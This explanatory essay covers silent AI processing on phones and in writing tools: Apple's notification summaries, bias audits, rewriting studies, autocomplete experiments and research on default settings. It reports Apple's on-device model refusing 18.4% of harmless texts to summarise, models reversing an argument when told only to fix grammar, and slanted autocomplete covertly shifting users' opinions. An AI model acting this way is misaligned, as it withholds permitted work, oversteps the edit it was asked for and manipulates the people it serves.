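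The model's small size may also contribute to these errors. Apple's model has about three billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone, so it can summarise private messages without sending them to a company's servers. Small models tend to make more mistakes than large ones, but in one audit a Google model a third of the size invented less than Apple's, so size can't explain everything.

Text also has no equivalent of the blur that shows where a photograph is uncertain. A language model that misinterprets a story still produces a grammatical phrase, and nothing in the phrase shows which words it came from. To check it, the reader has to open the stack of notifications and work out which alert it refers to.

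Critics suggested several remedies. Six Colors wanted the phone to summarise the full article instead of the headline, which is already a summary written by a person. That would give the model the missing context, though the phone would first have to fetch the article. lmnt.me's *AI Summaries* favoured showing three headlines and cutting off whatever didn't fit. Cutting can also mislead, but it adds no words, and readers can see that a headline cut off mid-phrase is incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) concluded that summarising headlines without human review is irresponsible. A newspaper can review its own alerts, but it isn't feasible to review summaries that millions of phones write separately, many of them from private messages.

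### Words under someone else's name

The false alerts appeared beside the BBC's logo and seemed to come from its app. Readers would think the BBC had reported Mangione's shooting, and those who knew the claim was false would think it had made a terrible mistake. This hurt the BBC's reputation, even though nobody there had written or approved the false alerts.

Each phone writes its own summaries, so a publisher such as the BBC doesn't receive a copy and can't tell how many people read a false one. The known errors came to light because readers, several of them journalists, posted screenshots. Users can report a bad summary to Apple, but when the BBC complained, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

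This feature does well on the last of the four questions about a change. The original alerts are still on the phone, and opening the stack shows them, whereas the Xerox scanners kept no copy of the true digit. The feature does worse on notice. In December 2024 the only sign was a small icon on the grouped alert, which readers had to recognise and understand. The feature was therefore a borderline case of silent processing for the phone's owner and completely silent for the publisher.

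The same is true for people who send personal messages. If a friend writes "I could have killed him" and the phone shortens it badly, the friend never learns what the recipient read. By contrast, when someone records a call in the Phone app, the phone automatically notifies the other participants before Apple Intelligence summarises the conversation. Suspending news summaries did not fix the problem for personal messages, and a reviewer at Android Authority found that the phone garbled even a one-to-one chat of about five minutes.

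### What the audits measured

Screenshots show that errors happen, but not how often. Two groups have since tested Apple's on-device model systematically, both through the interface Apple provides to outside developers.

To test for social bias, the non-profit AI Forensics wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main person's ethnicity. The model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. It mentioned the person's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Since the stories were otherwise the same, the difference must come from the model.

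The researchers also ran 200 real BBC headlines through the model. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%. This comparison is weaker because the men and women in real headlines differ in other ways, such as how famous they are.

The next test is closer to the Netanyahu error, because a faithful summary had to keep an ambiguity in the source. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model on more than 70,000 purpose-built short texts about two people in different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. The model assigned the pronoun to one of the two in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices matched a gender stereotype, such as a female nurse or a male surgeon. About half of all the summaries therefore added a stereotyped claim that the source did not contain, and another quarter added a claim that went against the stereotype.

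Another 900 texts concerned traits such as disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation. Apple's model invented a link in 15% of these, and 72% of the invented links matched a prejudice. In one example, the text said that one of two clients had tested positive but not which one, and the summary gave the result to the client described as gay. Google's Gemma3-1B, a smaller model, invented a link in 6% of the same texts, and 59% of those links were stereotyped. Apple's model therefore invented a stereotyped link in about 11% of these texts, and Google's in 3.5%. In its published principles, Apple promises to work continuously to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases".

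These percentages are not error rates for a real lock screen because, as AppleInsider points out, the researchers made the texts ambiguous on purpose, and most messages are clearer. But people do write ambiguous messages, often because both sides already know who "she" is, and a summary that names the wrong person could do harm in a family or an office.

The second audit used more ordinary material. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave Apple's model 310 texts to summarise, drawn from email, news and technical writing. Another language model judged that the source supported 86.2% of the summaries. This was the highest rate among four small models, and the lowest was 68.1%. Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4% of the texts, all of them harmless, while the other three refused none.

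On this measure, about one summary in seven contained something the source did not support. The figure is rough because no human checked the judgements, and a second judging model disagreed with the first in 12% of cases, nearly as large a share as the summaries that failed.

A more serious limitation is that both audits tested the general version of Apple's model. As Pandey and colleagues point out, Apple's own summaries use a version with extra training for that task, which outside developers can't access. That version may well do better. The audits also appeared before the public release of iOS 27, and The Decoder mentions reports that Apple was turning to Google's Gemini models for its devices. The figures are good evidence of the kinds of mistake a small model makes, but much weaker evidence of how often an iPhone makes them today.

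### Mail and priority alerts

Apple's mail program has shown message summaries since the 2024 launch. A communications firm, North Coast Communications (2025), ran 60 tests of the feature using emails whose content it controlled. Changing the order of the information changed what the summary picked out in ten of twelve tests. Identical emails sometimes produced different summaries at different times or on different devices, although most stayed the same. The firm sells communications advice and its test was small, so its numbers deserve little weight, but the result is plausible. It matters to anyone who sends a safety notice or a change of deadline, because two recipients of the same email may see different points in their summaries.

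An iPhone can also rank alerts instead of rewriting them. It puts priority notifications at the top of the stack, and a mode called Reduce Interruptions silences alerts it classifies as less important. In Apple's example, the mode would let through a text about collecting a child early from daycare. These features add no false words, but their mistakes are harder to notice. A reader can doubt a false summary such as "Netanyahu arrested", but a parent whose phone silences the daycare's text may not know there is a message to look for.

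Web search has a similar problem, except that the user has asked a question. In May 2024, the answers that Google's AI Overviews generated above some users' search results included advice to put non-toxic glue on pizza and a claim that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. Google called these "isolated examples". Few people will follow such absurd advice, so it is less dangerous than a plausible false headline.

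### Can the reader catch the mistakes?

The best argument for summaries is that phones receive too many alerts. Someone returning to sixty messages in a group chat wants to know whether the plan has changed. A rough answer is useful even if it's sometimes wrong, and anyone who needs the exact words can open the stack of notifications. Ryan Christoffel, a writer at 9to5Mac, found notification summaries among the most useful AI features when they first appeared, despite seeing about one inaccurate summary a week.

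But opening the stack takes the time that the summary was supposed to save, so the feature only helps people who usually trust it. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* asserts that very few users check what AI systems produce, but gives no figures. Whether people check probably depends on the error. A false report of Netanyahu's arrest would make many people tap to read more and discover the mistake. Few would tap on "vaccine lawyer", so less dramatic mistakes are the most likely to go unnoticed.

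Careful reading may not reveal errors either. Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high stated confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. They trained a classifier to tell right from wrong using 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging words. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were answers to factual questions, not summaries, and a human reader has general knowledge that the classifier lacked. Still, a two-word summary contains even fewer clues than a short answer.

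Running the model several times on the same question and withholding the answer if the results disagreed cut confident answers to questions with a false premise from 75% to 3%. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 83%. A phone could do the same with alerts and show the originals whenever its summaries conflicted. This would take several times as much computing and would miss any error the model makes every time.

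Apple's summaries seem to have improved. A month after iOS 26's public release, Christoffel could not recall any errors in the months since news summaries returned, and had seen no reports of new controversies (9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*). heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* had found odd news summaries in the test version that summer. One person's memory is weak evidence, particularly for errors that people notice only if they compare the summary with the original.

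## Do automatic writing aids change what people say and think?

Phones and mail programs also work on what their owners write, and those words go out under the owner's own name. The aids fall into five kinds, listed here from the least to the most intrusive:

1. Autocorrect replaces a word that looks like a typing error. On iPhones it is on by default and needs no tap, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*. Since iOS 17 the phone briefly underlines each corrected word, and the writer can tap it to choose another.
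2. Next-word suggestion shows likely words ahead of the cursor. iPhones have done this by default in most text fields since iOS 17, according to Gadget Hacks. Gmail's version, Smart Compose, also offers suggestions by default, and the writer accepts them with the Tab key (Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*). It depends on a group of "smart features" that Google leaves off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK.
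3. Suggested replies are short, complete answers to a message. They appear unasked, but the phone sends one only if the user picks it.
4. Tone changes make a finished message sound friendlier, for example, or more professional.
5. Full rewriting produces a new version of the whole text. A test version of iOS 27 handled both tone changes and rewriting through requests to Siri, as 9to5Mac reported.

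The aids that change the most text therefore wait for a request, while those that run unasked change a few words at a time. In practice, the line between requested and unrequested changes is less clear. On an iPhone, the space bar accepts an inline prediction, according to MacRumors, and people press it after almost every word. In February 2026, an iPhone owner complained on Apple's support forum that the phone kept inserting text just before a message was sent (*How do I disable automatic text response in iPhone 17 Pro Max?*). Another user suggested turning off inline predictions, but nobody confirmed the cause.

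Most research on rewriting is about help that people asked for. It is still relevant to silent processing, because someone who asks for a grammar check may get other kinds of changes without being told.

### When a grammar check changes the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft by hand. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared each model's revision with the student's own. They tried five instructions: improve the essay in general, make only minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

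One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Told to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so the sentence now gives a point in favour of the cars as the reason America is not ready for them. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". None of these changes corrected a grammatical error.

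The experts' comments might explain some of the changes, since they covered content as well as wording and could conflict with an instruction to fix only grammar. But no expert would have asked the model to swap the benefits and the drawbacks. When the researchers left the comments out, the emotional tone of the essays moved even further from the originals.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes across all the essays using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that contained none of the students' essays. The shift was largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but it also appeared when they were told to make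 minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

Embedding distance is a doubtful measure of meaning. It responds to style as well as content, and it can miss a reversal like the one above, which leaves most of the words in place. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) used one of the same embedding models on rewritten personal stories and drew the opposite conclusion. The rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts, which van Nuenen took as evidence that the meaning had survived. Both results could be right, because the studies used different texts. Asking the writers whether the new version still says what they meant would settle the matter, but neither study did that.

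Word counts are a cruder measure but easier to interpret, and they show that the models in the essay study went beyond minimal edits even when instructed to make only those. The models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while students revising their own essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers counted 28 of the 55 as light users, because they said the model had written less than 40% of their text and their chat records matched. These 28 included 12 people who refused to let it write any. The other 27 of the 55 were heavy users.

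Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people who wrote alone to write an essay that took no side. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. Light users' essays resembled the unaided ones.

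The 68.9% figure is weaker evidence than a fully randomised comparison would give, because the study randomised who could use the model but let people choose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might both rely on the model and write a neutral essay, even if the model had no influence. The study also used another language model to judge which side each essay took. The editing test avoids self-selection because the models revised every essay.

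For evidence from working life, the researchers studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. They compared about 9,000 reviews that a detector had classified as AI-written with 9,000 human reviews of the same submissions. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. That is a difference of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The AI-written reviews also commented less often on clarity and more often on reproducibility.

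### What rewriting removes from a personal story

Van Nuenen's study shows in more detail what happens to style. It used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, once to improve it while preserving its meaning, once to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and once with only the instruction to rewrite it. Van Nuenen then measured 13 features of style in the 2,700 rewrites.

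When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Connecting words such as "because" became rarer and abstract nouns such as "realization" more common, so the narrators gave fewer reasons and reflected more. One school leaver had ended a story about a break-up with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much less distressed.

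The stories also became harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original among the 300 by measuring style. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The method correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. The study had no human-edited versions for comparison, and a human editor would presumably hide some of a writer's habits too.

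Telling the models to keep the author's voice only partly reduced the changes. Van Nuenen expressed each change as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The average across features and models was 1.11 for the ordinary request to improve a story and 0.76 for the request that mentioned voice, a reduction of 32%.

Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice limited what they added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the growth in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", by only about 10–15%. The instruction sometimes backfired, as when Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted" to one writer's account of messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy.

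Van Nuenen's experiment can't identify the cause. The plain request to rewrite changed the stories just as much (1.16) as the request to improve them, so the word "improve" is not the cause. More likely, a model asked for a new version writes the text afresh in its default style. Instructions can reduce its flourishes, but they won't necessarily make it keep a writer's plain "I" or "can't". The word "voice" is also ambiguous, so the writer may mean "leave my odd phrasing alone" while the model produces something more expressive.

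### Suggestions that shift opinions

Autocomplete can affect a text earlier than rewriting does, because it offers words before the writer has decided what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the Tab key.

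People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side (*d* = 0.5). Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Writing shifted most among people who finished quickly, so some of the effect came from haste, but it also shifted among those who took four to six minutes.

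Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, and 30% did when it contradicted them.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the reason by replaying writing sessions to 19 new participants and asking what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared while participants were still working out what to say, and from then on participants were mainly deciding whether they agreed with them. Agreeing was easy, because most people can agree with some points on both sides. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another began pressing Tab to accept suggestions without reading to the end of the sentence.

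The participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or delete anything, but they did not control which ideas the assistant suggested. Even people who disliked a suggestion sometimes argued against it, and so wrote about a topic the assistant had introduced. The researchers found the same pattern in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, where the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the posts. Because this analysis reuses data from that experiment, it helps explain the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

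*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a two-part study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The study filled two gaps in the 2023 experiment. In the first part, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, to test whether the information alone would persuade them. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group. The list had a weaker effect.

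The second part recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to measure how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Views again moved towards the assistant's position, except in the control group, where they did not move.

Roughly three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second part of the study, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, according to co-author Mor Naaman in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would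 work better.

Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first part who accepted no suggestions. If so, turning down suggestions offers little protection, and counting accepted words would underestimate an assistant's influence.

These experiments show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do, not that Gmail or an iPhone keyboard pushes anyone towards a view on the death penalty. The suggestions in the 2026 study were also about 24 words long, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier research indicating that longer suggestions may sway opinions more. Nobody yet knows whether the shifts last. However, Google warns that the models behind Smart Compose can "reflect human cognitive biases", and a person may see its suggestions every working day for years rather than once for five minutes.

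### How the other person judges the sender

Suggested replies also affect the recipient, who forms an impression of the sender from words the sender may have selected rather than written. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomly chose, separately for each person, who could use Google's suggested replies. These replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages a minute.

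When people used more suggested replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. Access to the suggestions was random and the partners didn't know who had it, so the replies probably caused the better ratings. But people who suspected their partner of using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close. Their suspicions were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22), so some senders were probably rated lower for words they had typed themselves. Low opinions of a partner may also have caused suspicion, since someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine is answering.

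A more recent review, *Human 2.0?*, suggests that recipients object less to AI itself than to the idea that the sender has left the effort to it. Senders who use suggested replies therefore do best when the recipient doesn't know, which gives them little reason to mention it.

### Who gains, and what everyone loses

For most people the measured benefits are modest. In the 2023 experiment, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. Bhat and colleagues calculated that these participants finished only 7.5% sooner, because reading the suggestions took time. Jakesch and colleagues also cite several older studies in which autocorrect and word suggestions made typing worse.

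People who find typing slow or painful, such as those who select each letter with their eyes or a single switch, have much more to gain than fast typists. An English word takes about six keystrokes, including the space. If one press of Tab replaces those six, accepting 31% of a text cuts keystrokes by about a quarter. None of these experiments measured the benefit to people who struggle to type.

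Much of the evidence also leaves out second-language writers. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their trial. A person writing to a landlord or an employer in a new language may care far more about avoiding mistakes than about keeping their contractions, and may want a polished, impersonal style. But they may also find it harder to notice when a correction has changed a sentence's emphasis or meaning.

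The style that models converge on also suits some writers better than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms, according to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG*. A writer may gain fluency but lose details that only a local would have included. Each writer sees only their own text, so nobody is well placed to notice descriptions becoming alike.

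Having AI rewrite a whole passage is worthwhile for a routine email, but often not for a personal story or an argument. Correcting errors one at a time avoids much of the problem, because a writer who sees each correction separately has a fair chance of noticing that "benefits" and "drawbacks" have been swapped. That is much harder to notice in a paragraph that has been entirely rewritten. iOS 27 includes a feature that suggests spelling and grammar corrections as people type, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026).

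## How much does a default setting decide for people?

Many of the features described so far run because the user never turned them off, and a manufacturer might take that as approval. Researchers have studied defaults for decades, mostly outside software, and have found that many people keep the setting they start with, even when the choice is serious and changing the setting takes one click.

### Why people keep a default

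Researchers usually give three reasons, which can all apply at once.

Changing a setting takes effort, and someone who finds the default good enough may never look at the alternative. Governments and companies can raise or lower this effort. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

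People also treat a default as advice. Someone setting up a phone may assume that the manufacturer tried the camera with the setting on and off and chose the better option. People take this advice only if they trust whoever set the default. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less influence when that trust was missing.

People judge the alternatives against the default, and losses tend to feel larger than gains of the same size. If a phone has always smoothed its owner's skin in portraits, turning the filter off feels like losing something. If the phone has never smoothed skin, turning the filter on may feel like losing real detail.

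### The organ donation experiment

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, then at Columbia University, published an online experiment with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where people were organ donors only if they signed up, and another imagined a state where everybody was a donor unless they declined. Both groups could confirm or change their status with a mouse click. A third group had no default and had to choose.

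*In the Literature* (2005) describes a study in which 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 54 people, which gives the 40-point gap between opt-in and opt-out a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance. Effort can't explain much of it either, because changing the answer took one click.

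The group without a default shows what people choose when they have to decide. Its answers were close to those of the opt-out group, so it was the opt-in default that moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) argues that people work out such a preference when asked, so the form of the question can influence the answer.

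The same researchers compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to donate. In seven opt-out countries, between 86% and nearly 100% counted as consenting. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that many people misread these figures, and quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who described them as the percentage of people willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure is the percentage who have not objected, which includes anyone who has never heard of the rule.

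Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors per million people from 14.1 to 16.4 (16%). Families can still object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), also found more donations and transplants under opt-out rules, but concluded that the default was one factor among many.

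### The average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-in default with an opt-out one. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If people are choosing how much money to give and the amounts follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average person in the opt-out group gives more than about three-quarters of the people in the opt-in group do.

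In studies of yes-or-no choices, opt-out defaults raised the share of people choosing an option by 27 percentage points on average. If 40 in 100 people would turn a feature on themselves, an effect of that size would leave about 67 in 100 using it when it starts switched on.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones.

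To find out why, two trained coders rated how much each study's design made opting out an effort, made the default seem like advice, and made it feel like the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed like advice or felt like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. None tested a change like Chile's, which replaced a tick box with a notary, so the result is little help in judging the effect of a switch four menus deep.

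Time to think may also matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. People setting up a new phone usually want to get to the home screen, so they are probably closer to the hurried group.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Others include reminders and clearer labels. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. Two replies in the same journal argued that publication bias had inflated this figure.

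Publication bias arises when journals and researchers prefer positive results. Suppose twenty small teams test a useless reminder. By luck, one or two may get results suggesting it works, and if only those teams publish, a meta-analysis will show an effect that doesn't exist. Statisticians look for signs of this, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and try to estimate the missing results.

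*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reports that this adjustment reduced the average effect of a nudge to 0.04. The effect of nudges that provide information fell to zero. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The paper describes the evidence for this category as undecided.

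Other researchers doubt that the overall average means anything. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up some of the most extreme results in the original data. In one, cafeteria customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. Another involved putting vegetarian dishes in a separate section of a menu. Averaging the two does not show what a new nudge will do. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team accepted that some nudges may work and said they would now title their paper "No Overall Evidence". But they defended the average as a guide to what a randomly chosen nudge will achieve, and estimated that only about a fifth of the effects exceed 0.3.

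Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the correction. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The models in both replies assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that most of those failures went unpublished. The data would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and a few did a lot. Even under the critics' models, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

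The dispute continues. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a study that pooled 14 meta-analyses and again found no clear average effect after correction. It also found no reliable way to tell which nudges work.

The evidence for defaults holds up better than the evidence for most nudges, but it is still open to doubt. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) made an exception for defaults in the second reply to Mertens, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. But they based that exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. Jachimowicz's team checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, perhaps because researchers don't bother to publish another demonstration that defaults work. The team warned, however, that its checks are less reliable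 when results vary as much as these do.

It is reasonable to conclude that defaults often have a substantial effect, and that 0.68 is a poor forecast for any particular one.

### What is known about software

There is little direct evidence on software settings. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a review of attempts to influence how much personal information people disclose, included 84 nudges in its meta-analysis, but only four were defaults. The finding that defaults have more influence on consumer choices suggests that software defaults are powerful, but it comes mainly from purchasing decisions.

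Companies could measure the effect of a default precisely. Gmail's smart features start switched off in some countries and on in others, so Google could compare how many people use them. Apple could compare use in the weeks before and after iOS 18.3 turned Apple Intelligence on automatically. Companies have little reason to publish such figures, since much lower use when a feature starts switched off would suggest that many people never much wanted it.

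### Why silent processing is a harder case

The participants in these experiments saw the organ donation question on the screen, along with the current answer and a way to change it. When a phone silently alters a picture, its owner isn't shown any choice.

Silent processing changes how each of the three reasons works. The effort of opting out includes discovering that the processing exists, which is much harder than flipping a switch. People can't take a default as advice if they don't notice the setting. And the processed picture becomes the reference point without any comparison, because most owners assume it is what the camera captured.

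The share of people who keep a silent default is weak evidence of how many want it. Suppose half of a phone's owners would object to a certain kind of processing and half would like it, but only one in ten of each group knows about it. If the processing is on by default and every objector who knows about it turns it off, 95% of owners still keep it. If it is off by default and everyone who knows about it and likes it turns it on, only 5% use it, even though owners' preferences are the same.

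Let *k* be the share of owners who know about the processing, *r* the share who would refuse it, and *c* the share of informed objectors who find and use the switch. If knowing about the processing is unrelated to disliking it, the share of owners who leave it on is 1 − *krc*. A company that measures this share can't work out *r* unless it also knows *k* and *c*.

A default can still influence people who have been told about it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review article, reports that people respond to nudges about equally whether or not the nudges are disclosed, but respond more when a nudge favours something they already wanted. If that holds for software, a company whose default suits its users has little to lose by announcing it.

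### How companies have changed their defaults

In 2020, Google switched face retouching off by default, starting with the Pixel 4a. It had been on by default on earlier Pixel phones, according to T3. Droid Life's *For Your Wellbeing, Google Makes It Easier to Tell If Your Selfie Uses a Filter* reports that Google consulted child and mental health experts, ran several studies, and said that filters people don't know about can harm their wellbeing by quietly setting a standard of beauty. Under the guidelines in Google's *More controls and transparency for your selfies*, the app must also show clearly when a filter is on, and "when it's off, it should stay off".

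That last rule matters because a refusal means little if an update can reverse it. The guidelines cover only retouching, though, not generative zoom or Auto Best Take. Pixel 11 owners have more control over the general style of their pictures. The phone's Camera Looks include a "Natural" style with more muted detail, according to Android Authority. Owners can make any look their default, but the setting is hard to find, and a reviewer missed it until Google's press team pointed it out (9to5Google's *Pixel 11 lets you make any Camera Look default with this buried setting*).

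In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which saves pictures of a Windows computer's screen every few seconds so that the owner can search through past activity. Security researchers warned that the stored pictures would be valuable to anyone who broke into the computer. In June, before releasing the feature to the public, Microsoft made it opt-in, and when it went on general release in April 2025 it saved nothing until the user turned it on. Recall records content without altering it, but its default matters in the same way. Making it opt-in protected people who had never heard of it and so would not have known to turn it off.

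In February 2026, Mozilla added a single switch to version 148 of its Firefox browser that blocks the browser's generative AI features, including any added later. Users can also keep the features or choose among them individually. The switch makes refusing easier, and people who use it don't have to check the settings after every update, but it doesn't help those who don't know about it.

Microsoft's handling of Copilot, its AI assistant, shows how a company can make a default harder to leave. Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans and raised their prices. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers. Microsoft had told them to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. According to the regulator, subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot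 at the old price, but they only saw this option once they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to that plan.

If the regulator's account is right, the subscribers who stayed knew about the change, unlike the owner of a phone that silently alters pictures, but they lacked the option that many of them might have preferred. It would be a mistake to count them all as having chosen Copilot, because some may have paid for the assistant to keep their word processor.

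Meta's case was different because the default affected people who weren't using the feature. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, in its Meta AI assistant. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in a generated picture. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta didn't notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Android Authority reports instead that Meta had said it would notify them. Any notice would have come after someone had made the picture.

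The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA called for clear, documented consent. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* that some users said the opt-out switch had turned itself back on, though nobody confirmed this. On 10 July Meta withdrew the tagging feature, which it said had "missed the mark" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Image*, 2026).

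Muse Image itself remained, including its effects for Instagram Stories. Clara Fulks, a digital literacy consultant, told Straight Arrow News, in *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, that users could still remix other people's public content unless the owner opted out. Meta reversed the default in three days, but Fulks said it had not removed the pictures people had already made.

### Does keeping a default show consent?

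One argument, based on ordinary economics, is that people know what they want and will change a setting they dislike. By this reasoning, when the switch is easy to find and most people leave it alone, the company can fairly infer that they are content.

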